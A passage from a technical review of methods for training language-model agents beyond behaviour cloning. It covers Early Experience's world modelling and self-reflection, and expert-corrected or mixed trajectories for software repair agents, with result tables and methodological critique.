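Whether the alternative actions come from the agent or are chosen at random affects how far the data favour what the agent already does. If the agent proposes the same wrong action eight times, the data gain only one new outcome, while eight different random actions would add eight. But random actions include many mistakes that the agent would never make. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the two sources, so their ALFWorld results show that the outcomes of non-expert actions are useful, but not that the actions have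 to be the agent's own.

### Predicting the next observation

Implicit world modelling trains the agent to write the environment's response, given the history and an action:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWM}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(o_i^j \mid h_i, a_i^j).$$

The data also include the expert's own actions and their results. After one pass through these examples, the agent moves to ordinary behaviour cloning with the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$, which updates the same parameters $\theta$. The finished agent makes no predictions while it works on a task, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the world model implicit.

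Learning how the environment works should help the agent choose better actions. For example, to predict "Nothing happens" when the agent reaches for a mug across the room, the model has to represent the rule that the agent must be near an object to take it. Cloning can then build on that rule instead of inferring it from demonstrations that never show it being broken.

Some observations are too long or noisy to make good targets. In WebShop, the target is a summary of about 345 characters describing the next page. In WebArena, the model being trained writes the summaries, and in SearchQA it summarises the documents that each search returns.

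This loss can be used without judging whether the alternative action was good. If the agent opens the second drawer where the expert opened the third, the record of what was in the second drawer is still true. Alternatives that are as sensible as the expert's action cause trouble for KnowSelf and Agentic-DPO, but they are harmless here, at least until the cloning stage.

### Explaining the expert's choice

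For self-reflection, a language model receives the history, the expert's action, the alternatives and the results of all of them. It writes an internal monologue $c_i$ on why the expert's action is the most suitable. The agent then trains to produce the monologue followed by the action, from the history alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SR}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(c_i, a_i \mid h_i).$$

The published formula has a separate explanation for each alternative, but the prompt published with it covers all the alternatives at a step in a single monologue. Zhang and colleagues mix these examples with the ordinary demonstrations.

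The paper's example is a shopping task with a budget of 20 dollars. The expert clicks on a blue shirt for 15 dollars, and the alternative is a red one for 30. The explanation for the expert's choice is that the red shirt matches the colour preference but exceeds the budget, while the blue one meets both the style requirement and the budget. The agent should learn from this to check the price before it buys, which is useful for other products too. However, the explanation is one-sided, because it includes the customer's preference for red but omits that the blue shirt doesn't match it.

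Zhang and colleagues get the explanations by prompting "the same language model" that they train, not a stronger one. Self-reflection therefore needs an expert for the actions but not for the reasoning, whereas Chen and colleagues use a 110-billion-parameter model to write the reflections. For TravelPlanner, Zhang and colleagues name Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the writer, so it is unclear whether the other two models trained on their own explanations there.

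### Results in eight environments

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in each of eight environments. Four appeared earlier in this report: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop and the retail tasks of τ-bench. In TravelPlanner, the agent plans a trip of several days within a budget and other constraints. BFCLv3 tests sequences of function calls, such as commands that move files. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions that take several searches and is scored on the word overlap between its answer and the correct one. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on simulated websites, including an online shop's administration pages and a discussion forum.

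The table gives the average over the three models. All figures are percentages of tasks completed, except for SearchQA.

| Environment | Cloning | Implicit world modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 78.9 | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| ScienceWorld | 53.4 | 57.3 | 60.7 |
| TravelPlanner | 17.8 | 25.2 | 32.0 |
| BFCLv3 | 21.3 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| τ-bench | 31.4 | 35.2 | 36.6 |
| SearchQA | 39.6 | 41.4 | 40.8 |
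| WebShop | 46.9 | 58.3 | 57.7 |
| WebArena-Lite | 5.1 | 8.1 | 7.3 |

Both methods beat cloning with every model in every environment. The largest gain was on WebShop, where implicit world modelling raised the 3B model's score from 41.8 to 60.2 percent. Self-reflection helped most on TravelPlanner, where it added 12.8 to 15.0 points. With it, the 8B model produced 58 acceptable plans out of 180 instead of 31.

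Other gains are small in absolute terms. On WebArena-Lite, they range from two to six more tasks out of 165. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B there by updating only a small set of added parameters. It completed 13.3 percent of tasks after cloning, 16.4 percent after world modelling and 15.2 percent after self-reflection. The BFCLv3 percentages fit a test of 75 tasks, so a gain of 4.0 points is three tasks. None of these results has an error estimate. The evidence that the methods help is mainly the consistent direction of the results and the large gains on WebShop and TravelPlanner.

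The TravelPlanner gain may come partly from the researchers' own knowledge of the task. They had the model consider budget limits, minimum stays, restaurant variety and the return journey when it wrote its explanations. A finished plan has to satisfy rules like these, and an agent trained on actions alone would have to infer them from 45 demonstrations.

### The average gain

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, reported an average gain of 9.6 points over cloning. The 2026 version omits this figure. Its main results, across three models and eight environments, show average gains of 5.0 points for implicit world modelling and 6.5 for self-reflection. Choosing the better method for each model in each environment raises the average only to 7.2. The 9.6-point figure could therefore describe only a selection of the results, and the 2026 version doesn't identify such a selection.

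### Matching the amount of training

Zhang and colleagues chose the number of training updates that suited cloning in each environment, and say they used the same number for their own methods. The published ALFWorld settings seem inconsistent with this. Cloning there took two passes through its data, or about 42,000 examples. A single pass through the world-modelling data covers 189,279 examples, and the cloning stage comes after that. Self-reflection also took two passes, but through a larger dataset than cloning used.

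Extra training is still unlikely to explain most of the gains. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a Qwen3-8B agent trained to imitate demonstrations and gave it three more passes through them. Its success rate in ALFWorld went from 85.7 to 84.8 percent, and its average score in ScienceWorld went from 21.9 to 22.0. It improved noticeably only in WebShop, from 28.0 to 31.4 percent.

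### Unfamiliar conditions and later reinforcement learning

Demonstrations cover few situations, so knowing what other actions do should help most in unfamiliar conditions. Zhang and colleagues tested this in three environments. In ALFWorld's new rooms, the 8B agent trained by behavior cloning completed 63.3 percent of tasks, compared with 72.7 percent with self-reflection training and 78.1 percent with implicit world modelling. The other two tests used SearchQA questions from other collections and BFCLv3 tasks with missing functions, missing details or a large amount of irrelevant data.

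Over the three environments, implicit world modelling gained an average of 4.8 points in unfamiliar conditions and 3.5 in familiar ones, while self-reflection gained 4.6 and 4.1. Both methods gained more in unfamiliar conditions, as expected, but the difference was modest. The averages also include some losses. When BFCLv3 withheld a function that the task needed, self-reflection lowered Qwen's success rate from 5.3 to 2.7 percent and the 8B model's from 1.3 percent to zero, although these are differences of one or two tasks.

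Where rewards are available, Early Experience can also prepare an agent for reinforcement learning. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's success rate before and after the same amount of training with GRPO.

| Starting point | WebShop, before | WebShop, after | ALFWorld, before | ALFWorld, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.0 | 0.8 | 25.0 | 83.6 |
| Cloning | 47.3 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 93.8 |
| Implicit world modelling | 58.6 | 91.4 | 85.9 | 97.7 |
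| Self-reflection | 58.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 98.5 |

The untrained agent learned almost nothing from GRPO in WebShop, presumably because it hardly ever made a successful purchase that would earn a reward. Early Experience's lead over cloning there was about as large after reinforcement learning as before it.

Zhang and colleagues report that the lead never reversed, which is true of SearchQA's average over four collections of questions but not of every collection. On MuSiQue, which supplied the questions for reinforcement learning, Qwen scored 47.7 when it started from cloning, 45.9 from implicit world modelling and 46.5 from self-reflection.

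### The same actions as rejected examples

Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, using the expert's actions as preferred and the alternatives as rejected. The model reached 53.1 percent in WebShop and 82.8 percent in ALFWorld, better than cloning but below both versions of Early Experience. Training collapsed within tens of updates, and these scores come from the best checkpoints saved before the collapse.

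The comparison suggests that the results of an action contain more information than the fact that the expert did something else. But Agentic-DPO and KnowSelf needed to add a cloning term to the DPO loss to get good results, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention adding one. A stable version of DPO might have closed some of the gap.

### Fewer demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues also trained the 8B model on fewer demonstrations. With an eighth of the WebShop data, about 200 human shopping trips, the better version of Early Experience completed 46.9 percent of tasks and the other version 38.3 percent, according to their conference poster. In this experiment, cloning completed 25.8 percent with an eighth of the demonstrations and 45.3 percent with all of them.

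The main results table gives 47.3 percent for cloning on all the data, slightly above the 46.9. It is safer to conclude that one version, using an eighth of the demonstrations, roughly matched cloning on all of them than that it outperformed it. The 21-point gain over cloning on the same small dataset is much stronger evidence.

In ALFWorld, Early Experience with half of the demonstrations beat cloning with all of them. This is a less demanding test, because halving the data lowered cloning's score by only about three points.

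Interaction with the environment replaces the missing demonstrations. The full WebShop dataset contains about 107,000 outcomes of non-expert actions, seven for every expert step. Collecting these outcomes in a simulator takes little more than computing time, while every demonstration requires a person's attention.

### Why self-reflection needs only a few alternatives

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of alternatives $K$. In WebShop, implicit world modelling improved steadily, from 47.7 percent with one alternative to 58.6 with eight. Self-reflection scored about 50 percent with one alternative, between 57 and 60 with two or four, and about 50 again with eight.

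One reason is that a larger set is more likely to contain an action as good as the expert's. Suppose that each alternative has a 20 percent chance of being equally good, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is equally good is then

$$1 - 0.8^K,$$

which is 36 percent for two alternatives, 59 percent for four and 83 percent for eight. The model still has to explain why the expert's action was better than all of them, so it must sometimes invent a fault. For implicit world modelling, a good alternative is simply one more true record.

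Zhang and colleagues add that current models have trouble comparing many actions and outcomes at once. But the best number of alternatives probably depends on the task. Self-reflection produced the largest gains on TravelPlanner, where the model compared the expert's choice with up to 30 alternatives. Prices, budgets and minimum stays may make faults in a travel plan easier to identify than those in a shopping trip.

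### Explanations that contain the outcome

The model that writes an explanation has seen the results of every action, but the agent has to produce the same explanation before it acts. Suppose the mug is in the third of six closed drawers, and the expert opens that drawer. A natural explanation is that the mug is in the third drawer. The agent then trains to write this sentence while all the drawers are closed and it can't know where the mug is, so it learns to state a guess as a fact.

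One of Zhang and colleagues' published training examples has this fault. A τ-bench customer gives the name Sophia Nguyen and a postcode, and the expert looks up the account. The explanation before the lookup already contains `sophia_nguyen_2370`, the account identifier that the lookup then returns. An agent that learns to do this may make up identifiers for other customers. This does no damage if the agent still performs the lookup, but it could if the agent relies on the invented identifier.

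The same example shows how the procedure can create mistakes. All the alternatives call `find_user_id_by_name_and_zip`, a tool that doesn't exist, because the real name lacks the "and". When collecting alternatives for τ-bench, Early Experience hid the expert's tool from the agent so that it would try others. The agent probably guessed the name of the tool it needed, and the explanation then treats the guess as a poor choice.

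According to Zhang and colleagues, the advantage of self-reflection over STaR is that it uses observed results, whereas STaR's rationales may contain invented facts. The results do prevent some inventions, but they also introduce true facts that the agent can't yet know. One could remove these by checking every factual statement in an explanation against the history. Implicit world modelling has a milder form of the problem. It also trains the agent to guess the contents of closed drawers, but the guess isn't a premise for the next action.

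### When the expert was wrong

The self-reflection prompt assumes that the expert was right. It instructs the model to compare the actions, "explaining why each may be less optimal", and then to justify the expert's choice. If the expert made a mistake, the agent learns the mistake along with an argument for it.

The explanation includes an argument against the alternative even when the alternative is equally good. In the earlier example of the blue headphones, the reason given against the pair with ears is that it may not be the desired style, although the customer expressed no preference about ears.

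Zhang and colleagues knew that some of their demonstrations were poor. The ALFWorld and ScienceWorld demonstrations are optimal, but those for WebShop come from people and those for WebArena from other agents. For self-reflection in WebShop, they used only trajectories of fewer than 15 steps, which left 6,235 of the 15,464 steps. This filter removes trajectories with long detours, but not short ones that end in buying the wrong product.

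In WebArena, Early Experience discarded explanations that supported a different action from the expert's, which left 3,190 examples from 7,044 expert steps. The model apparently often wrote such explanations even when instructed to defend the expert's choice. Many of them were presumably bad, since the untrained models completed less than 2 percent of the tasks. Others may have been right that the expert's choice was poor or arbitrary. The filter can't distinguish the two cases, and the agent still learns to copy the expert's actions at the discarded steps because those steps remain in the ordinary demonstrations.

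### A test on newer models

Liu and colleagues tested their own implementation of self-reflection on two newer models, with three runs each. They also tested their own method, which uses the same pairs of actions differently. It shows the model the expert's action and one alternative in random order, lets it reason freely, and rewards it for choosing the expert's action. Cloning follows as a second stage. The table gives success rates in percent for ALFWorld and WebShop, and average scores out of 100 for ScienceWorld.

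| Model and training | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, cloning | 85.7 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-reflection | 86.4 | 30.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, choosing between actions, then cloning | 89.8 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, cloning | 62.6 | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-reflection | 42.6 | 13.3 | 9.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, choosing between actions, then cloning | 74.5 | 14.8 | 10.4 |

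With Qwen3-8B, self-reflection produced much smaller gains than in the original experiments, and in WebShop three more passes of cloning did as well as self-reflection. With Olmo, self-reflection lowered the ALFWorld success rate by 20 points, far more than the variation between runs.

This isn't a full replication, because Liu and colleagues used one alternative per step, whereas two to four worked best for Zhang and colleagues, and they didn't test implicit world modelling. Olmo's score may also have fallen because of a difficulty with this kind of training target, since SAND, another method that trains on written deliberation, lowered it to 36.9 percent. Still, the results show that the benefit of self-reflection depends on the model or on details of the procedure.

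Liu and colleagues' alternative does better without carrying out any of the actions. Its reward is still based on the assumption that the expert was right, but the model isn't trained to copy a fixed explanation, so there is no explanation for an outcome to leak into. This weakens the case that self-reflection works because the agent sees the results. A direct test would give the model that writes the explanations the same alternatives with and without their results.

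Training on explanations may also help by preserving abilities that cloning erodes. After cloning on ALFWorld demonstrations, Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 51.5 to 44.6 percent. After self-reflection, it was 51.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues also found that forcing the cloned 8B agent to reason at length before acting reduced its success rate from 80.5 to 25.8 percent in ALFWorld and from 47.3 percent to zero in WebShop. More recently, *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) examined whether an agent can improve by training on its own reflections alone.

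### One step from the demonstration

Early Experience explores only one step away from the expert's path. If the agent walks to the cabinet with the cold mug, the data record that it arrived there, but the next example returns to the expert's path at the microwave. Implicit world modelling may help the agent avoid the error, but neither version of the method teaches it what to do at the cabinet. Most of the covariate shift that DAgger addresses therefore remains.

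Many mistakes also look harmless after one step. A bad change to a program may produce no error until the tests run much later. TravelPlanner gives unusually informative feedback because it shows the money spent and left after each choice.

The method is also limited when the environment can't list every valid action. The agent then has to propose the alternatives itself, such as search queries or free-form actions on a website, so the data contain only mistakes that it proposes. SearchQA and WebArena-Lite are the two environments of this kind, and they had the smallest average gains. WebArena-Lite is also the hardest of the eight environments, so the limited alternatives may not be the cause.

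A practical obstacle is that the environment must be reset to the expert's position after every trial, which for ALFWorld means undoing about 168,000 actions. Zhang and colleagues cite the lack of reliable simulators and reset mechanisms as a reason reinforcement learning is difficult for real-world agents. Their own method doesn't need a reward, but it still needs a reliable simulator and a way to reset it.

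How serious this is depends on the action. An agent can try 30 searches at every step without changing anything. But one alternative in the headphones example is to click "Buy Now", which would place an order in a live shop. Developers could restrict the trials to actions that are safe to undo, but the agent would then never observe the results of its most harmful mistakes.

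## Software repair agents: own, expert and mixed trajectories compared

Early Experience carries out an agent's wrong action and then returns to the demonstration. To learn what to do after a mistake, the agent needs examples that continue from the mistake, and either the agent or an expert can supply the continuation. Software repair is useful for comparing the two because tests show whether an attempt fixed the bug, and attempts often take dozens of steps, so mistakes can build up.

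The main comparison is by Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*. In their method, the agent being trained (the student) starts a task and a stronger model (the expert) finishes it.

### Three sources of trajectories

They compared three kinds of training data:

- **Own successes.** The student attempts each task alone.
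- **Expert trajectories.** The expert does the whole task, as in ordinary behaviour cloning.
- **Mixed trajectories.** The student acts until a randomly chosen step between 0 and 30, and the expert continues from there to the end.

In all three cases, only attempts that pass the project's tests enter the data.

At the handover, the software keeps the history but rewrites it in the format that the expert normally uses. The expert isn't told that another model took the earlier steps. If the student takes the first $k$ of $T$ steps, the loss covers only what follows:

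$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mixed}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=k+1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

The student's steps remain in the history $h_t$, so the model reads them but doesn't learn to produce them. If the student submits its solution before the handover, there is nothing to train on and the attempt is dropped.

DAgger would ask the expert for one action at every history the student reaches. If the expert instead finishes the task, tests can check its work, but only its first action responds to a history that the student made alone. After 20 more expert steps, the history is largely the expert's. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger's guarantee no longer applies.

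The tasks come from *SWE-smith* (2025), which also supplied about 5,000 successful trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The larger student, a 32B Qwen2.5-Coder model, had already been trained on 2,000 of these. The other 3,000 served as its expert data, and Claude was also the expert that finished its mixed trajectories. A 7B student had already been trained on all 5,000, and its expert was a 32B open model trained on the same data.

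The covariate shift remained after cloning. Lauffer and colleagues ran Claude and two models cloned on its trajectories 50 times each on ten tasks. They used a text-embedding model to convert the history at each step into a vector, then measured the distance between the cloned models' vectors and Claude's. The distance dipped until about step 10, rose sharply until step 30 and then kept rising slowly.

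### What the mixed trajectories added

The table shows how the 32B student did on SWE-bench Verified after further training.

| Added training data | Tasks solved (%) | Out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 156 |
| 2,000 expert trajectories | 34.4 | 172 |
| 3,000 expert trajectories | 36.0 | 180 |
| 961 mixed and 961 expert | 39.0 | 195 |
| 961 mixed and 2,000 expert | 40.0 | 200 |

Replacing half of the expert data with mixed data, while keeping the number of trajectories about the same, led the agent to solve 23 more tasks. An agent trained on the best combination solved 20 more tasks than one trained on 3,000 expert trajectories. A gap of 20 tasks could be due to chance if the two agents had faced different samples of tasks, but it fits the 7B results, where mixed trajectories also gave larger gains than full expert ones. Early experiments suggested that mixed and expert data worked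 better together than alone.

The absolute score is harder to interpret. *SWE-smith* reported 40.2 percent for its 32B model, which was trained to imitate 5,016 expert trajectories, but Lauffer and colleagues measured 36.4 percent when they tested the same model. The best mixed model, trained on 4,961 trajectories including those from its earlier training, beat it by 3.6 points under the same test conditions. That lead is slightly smaller than the 3.8-point difference between the two measurements of the older model.

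Lauffer and colleagues also divided the mixed trajectories by when the expert took over. With handovers at steps 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30, the trained students solved 31.0, 32.4 and 32.6 percent of tasks, respectively. They conclude that later handovers help more, but the highest and lowest results differ by only eight tasks. Each dataset was also small, with 372 mixed and 372 expert trajectories, and the trained students were barely better than the starting student.

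### Training on the student's own steps

Training the 32B student on its own successes sharply lowered its score, but the same training made little or no difference to the 7B student. Every 7B dataset also contained 1,000 of Claude's original trajectories, which may have prevented a similar drop.

Lauffer and colleagues tested the student's actions as training targets more cleanly by leaving the mixed trajectories unchanged and extending the loss to the student's part. The second change in the table below removes a filter for repetitive behaviour. SWE-bench Lite is a set of 300 simpler tasks.

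| Training | 32B student, SWE-bench Verified (%) | 7B student, SWE-bench Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 31.2 | 13.3 |
| Full method | 40.0 | 17 |
| Loss on the student's part as well | 31.8 | 17 |
| No filter for repetition | 36.4 | 11 |

For the 32B student, including its own steps in the loss removed almost the entire gain. Both runs used the same tasks and expert actions, and the difference of 41 tasks between them is too large to attribute to chance.

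The reasons for failure also changed, according to GPT-5's classification of each model's unresolved attempts. Among those that ended in a submitted solution, failure to follow instructions accounted for 40.8 percent for the starting student, 24.2 percent after training with the full method and 47.0 percent after training without the mask. Training on the student's steps seems to have preserved habits that the expert's steps would have replaced.

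This explains a lack of improvement better than it explains a decline. As with STaR, training a model on a limited number of its own attempts makes it more certain of whatever they contain, and a successful repair may contain a few decisive steps and dozens that contributed nothing.

### Loops that pass the tests

Repetition is the clearest example. Lauffer and colleagues found that open models often read files in small chunks, over and over, sometimes until they run out of steps. If the task is easy enough, the agent still fixes the bug eventually, and the whole attempt counts as a success. In a mixed trajectory, an attempt that contains a loop can also succeed because the expert rescues it.

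One published trajectory shows such a rescue. The task was to fix YamlLint, a program that checks configuration files, so that it would accept a list of file patterns to ignore as well as a string. The student found the relevant file, `config.py`, within its first few steps. It then read that file and two others in chunks of 50 lines, went back to the beginning and reread two of them. After 29 turns, it still hadn't changed anything.

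The expert took over while the student was partway through reading `config.py`. It used its first two actions to read the next two chunks, as the student would have done. It then identified the problem, wrote a script to reproduce the error, changed the code and ran the tests. The student had done no damage for the expert to repair. The model can learn from this example when to stop reading.

The filter removes a trajectory if it contains the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. This excluded 8.5 percent of the trajectories in the 7B setting and 3.6 percent in the 32B setting. (The YamlLint trajectory has more than 20 file views in a row. Lauffer and colleagues present it as part of their training data, so their software may apply the rule differently from the published description.)

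Filtering raised the 7B student's score by 6 points, and without it the student ended up worse than before training. For the 32B student, excluding 45 trajectories added 3.6 points, or 18 tasks. This effect is surprisingly large, since the loss already ignored the student's part of every trajectory. One explanation is that the expert sometimes continues a loop it finds in the history, as it briefly did with YamlLint, and those actions count as training targets. This should happen more in the 7B setting, where the expert was also a model prone to loops. Some of the 32B difference may also be chance.

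### The earlier result from SWE-Gym

The problem with training a model on its own successes had appeared a year earlier, in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduced 2,438 repair tasks from 11 Python projects. Fine-tuning a 32B Qwen2.5-Coder model on 491 successful trajectories by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score on SWE-bench Lite from 3.0 to 15.3 percent.

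The fine-tuned model then made six attempts at each training task, and 868 of the roughly 14,600 attempts succeeded. Pan and colleagues trained the base model again on these successes and the original 491 expert trajectories together. The score fell to 8.7 percent, or about 26 tasks instead of 46. All the expert data was still included, so the added successes must have caused the drop.

Pan and colleagues offered no tested explanation, but suggested that a stronger base model or more advanced reinforcement learning might give better results. Repeated actions may have contributed. The fine-tuned model repeated an action three times in a row in 18.1 percent of its attempts on SWE-bench Lite, and they describe no filter for repetition. Only 6 percent of attempts succeeded, so the data must also have favoured the easiest tasks.

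Self-training did better when the agent had fewer choices to make. In another experiment, the software led the model through fixed stages, such as finding the relevant code and then editing it. The model made 30 attempts at each of 230 easier tasks, and the training data included at most two successful attempts per task, preferably the shortest. After two rounds, a 7B model's score on SWE-bench Lite rose from 7.0 to 10.0 percent, a gain of nine tasks, and a 32B model's score rose from 19.0 to 19.7 percent, a gain of two tasks.

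The same attempts were more useful for training a judge. Pan and colleagues trained a second model to predict from a trajectory whether the solution would pass the tests, and used it to choose among several attempts by the agent. With eight attempts to choose from, a judge trained on both expert trajectories and the agent's own reached about 27 percent on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on expert trajectories alone levelled off at about 22 percent. The judge has to detect the agent's typical mistakes, so it helps to train it on examples of them, including the failed attempts that rejection sampling would discard.

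### Limits of the three-way comparison

Both students in Lauffer and colleagues' experiments had already been trained to imitate expert demonstrations. The results therefore apply to choosing what data to add after that first round of training. The mixed trajectories might be much worse if a student without this training began them.

The expert was also a stronger model, so its data differ from the student's own in quality as well as in familiarity to the student. A fairer test of familiarity would compare the student's successes with those of another model of equal ability. The masking experiment avoids part of this problem, but the student's part of a mixed trajectory is only the beginning of an attempt that might have failed without help.

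The tasks also favour the expert, because Lauffer and colleagues chose the main set for having only tasks that Claude had already solved. On this set, the mixed attempts succeeded 62.3 percent of the time and the student alone 36 percent. The mixed data came from one pass over the tasks, while the student's data came from three, which produces more repeats of the easy tasks. Lauffer and colleagues had found that too many trajectories from one task reduce performance. On 2,476 additional tasks, only 12 percent of the mixed attempts succeeded.

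The 32B comparison also combines mixed trajectories with expert ones, but uses the student's own successes alone. The natural counterpart would have been to combine those successes with expert trajectories too. SWE-Gym's result makes it doubtful that this combination would have done well, but that experiment had no filter for loops.

An agent's own successes can still be useful training data. They helped the WebShop agent that stopped clicking through to the next page, although they also narrowed its behaviour. Shopping attempts take far fewer steps than software repairs, so a successful attempt has less room for useless actions.

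### Student and teacher taking turns

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li and colleagues choose at random, at every step, whether the student's or the teacher's action takes effect ("teacher" is their word for the expert). The teacher's chance of acting falls as training goes on, but it supplies the training target at every history, even when the student's action takes effect. This is closer to the original DAgger than a mixed trajectory with a single handover, which doesn't give the model a correction for each of the student's steps.

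The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. Training used 2,338 SWE-Gym tasks. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, excluding 34 that Li and colleagues couldn't set up.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Cloning the teacher's successes | 22.9 | 23.4 |
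| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Student and teacher take turns | 27.3 | 29.8 |

In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone, and training then moves its token probabilities closer to the teacher's. This requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their models.

Taking turns did best with both students. It solved 20 more tasks than cloning at 4B and 30 more at 8B. It beat distillation by 18 and 17 tasks, and a single handover by 13 and 12. Each of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the order is the same for both students. GRPO's poor result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because it trained on only 293 tasks and started from models that rarely succeeded.

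More demonstrations didn't close the gap. On 100 of the test tasks, the cloned 4B agent levelled off at about 20 percent, while taking turns reached 26 percent. Li and colleagues also measured how far the student's token probabilities were from the teacher's at histories the student reached alone. With cloning, this distance fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.13, while it stayed near 0.10 with either way of combining student and teacher. One would expect this rebound if the cloned agent kept fitting the teacher's histories more closely while its behaviour elsewhere drifted.

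*SAGE-OPD* (2026) notes that a student's early errors can lead to histories so unlike the teacher's own that the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable. Having the teacher take many of the early turns while the student is still weak reduces this risk.

### How many steps the teacher should take

Taking turns requires a teacher action at every step of every attempt, and a single handover requires the teacher to act for the rest of the task. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), from researchers at Stanford and New York University, examines a method that needs fewer teacher actions. The student attempts a task, and the teacher takes over at a random step and stops after a few steps, whether or not the task is finished. The researchers add every continuation to the data without checking it, then retrain the base model on the original demonstrations and the new continuations together.

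One of their examples asks the agent to save a list of file names without the leading `./`. The student's command kept the prefix, and a preview of the saved file showed this. The teacher took over and, in three steps, changed the command to write only the names, inspected the file and confirmed that the task was done. The full demonstration for the same task used the right command immediately, so it doesn't show how to notice and correct the mistake.

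The study covers three environments:

- **HotpotQA** has questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, with at most five steps per question. The student was a 3B Qwen model and the teacher a 235B one.
- **TB-Dev** has 70 command-line tasks. The student was Qwen3-8B, and the teacher was GLM-4.6.
- **ALFWorld** is the household simulator. The student had only 0.5 billion parameters, and the teacher was an 8B model that the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning.

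The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with the student after its first round of cloning. The row for more demonstrations shows the best result for any number of demonstrations. I rounded figures derived from the published differences.

| Added data | HotpotQA | TB-Dev | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| More full demonstrations | +1.1 | +2.2 | +2.8 |
| One teacher step per attempt | +1.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
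| A few teacher steps (2, 3 and 5 respectively) | +1.6 | +7.7 | +2.2 |
| Teacher continues to the end | +1.6 | +8.2 | +4.0 |

On HotpotQA and TB-Dev, a few teacher steps beat any number of additional demonstrations, and the total teacher cost was lower. The lead on HotpotQA was only 0.5 points, but with 7,405 test questions it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the teacher cost was 20 percent lower. On TB-Dev, the lead was 5.4 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 10.4), and the teacher cost was 83 percent lower.

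The saving on TB-Dev is large because extra demonstrations helped little. Agents cloned from demonstrations improved from 11.4 percent with 1,520 demonstrations to a best score of 13.6 percent with about 11,400. Adding 760 three-step continuations raised the score to 19.1 percent, and the final dataset contained only 760 of the original demonstrations.

On ALFWorld, by contrast, letting the teacher take five steps did slightly worse than adding more demonstrations, although it used about a quarter fewer teacher tokens. Letting the teacher finish gave a better average than more demonstrations, but the 1.1-point lead could easily be chance, and this approach used only 5 percent fewer teacher tokens. Household tasks can require a long search, so the teacher may not show anything useful in five steps.

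A single step, meaning one new training target per attempt in a single round, was too little in both TB-Dev and ALFWorld. This is consistent with the good results from taking turns, because Li and colleagues collected a teacher action at every step of an attempt and repeated the process as the student improved.

### What a teacher step costs

Several consecutive steps are cheaper than the same number of steps scattered over different attempts. Before it can act, the teacher has to read the student's whole history. Companies that sell access to models charge much less for text that the model has just processed, because they can reuse the earlier computation. The study therefore estimates the cost as

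$$C = p_{\text{in}}(N_{\text{in}} - N_{\text{cache}}) + p_{\text{cache}}N_{\text{cache}} + p_{\text{out}}N_{\text{out}},$$

where $N_{\text{in}}$ is the number of tokens the teacher reads, $N_{\text{cache}}$ the number of those it has already processed, and $N_{\text{out}}$ the number it writes. Each $p$ is the matching price per token. Typically, reused text costs about a tenth as much as new text, and written text costs four to five times as much.

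Suppose the history has 10,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, of which the teacher writes 300. Suppose also that each token costs 1 unit when the teacher first reads it, 0.1 when it is reused and 5 when the teacher writes it. The first step then costs 11,500 units, the second 3,500 and the third 3,600, or 18,600 in total. Three single steps, each from a different history of 10,000 tokens, would cost 34,500. In TB-Dev, taking three steps per attempt instead of one raised the score by 7.8 points and the total teacher cost by only 11 percent.

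These totals include the original demonstrations and any continuations the researchers later discarded. The ALFWorld figures count only the tokens the teacher wrote, not the long histories it read, because the researchers ran that teacher on their own hardware.

### Which attempts the teacher should continue

Lauffer and colleagues keep a continuation only if the final code passes the tests, so they generate many that they throw away. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* found no clear benefit from such a check. Discarding unsuccessful continuations changed accuracy by −0.3 points in HotpotQA and +1.2 in ALFWorld, and either change could be due to chance. A check also skews the data towards mistakes that are easy to recover from, because the teacher succeeds more often after those. Software repair may still need a check, but Lauffer and colleagues didn't test their method without one.

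Having the teacher continue only the attempts that the student had failed, rather than every attempt, reduced the teacher's total cost by 30 percent in HotpotQA and 42 percent in ALFWorld. Accuracy differed by at most 0.14 points, provided that training used only the first few teacher steps. Dropping the later steps in HotpotQA removed just 1.6 percent of the training tokens and raised accuracy by 0.3 points. The researchers suspect that very long continuations come from tasks on which the teacher struggled.

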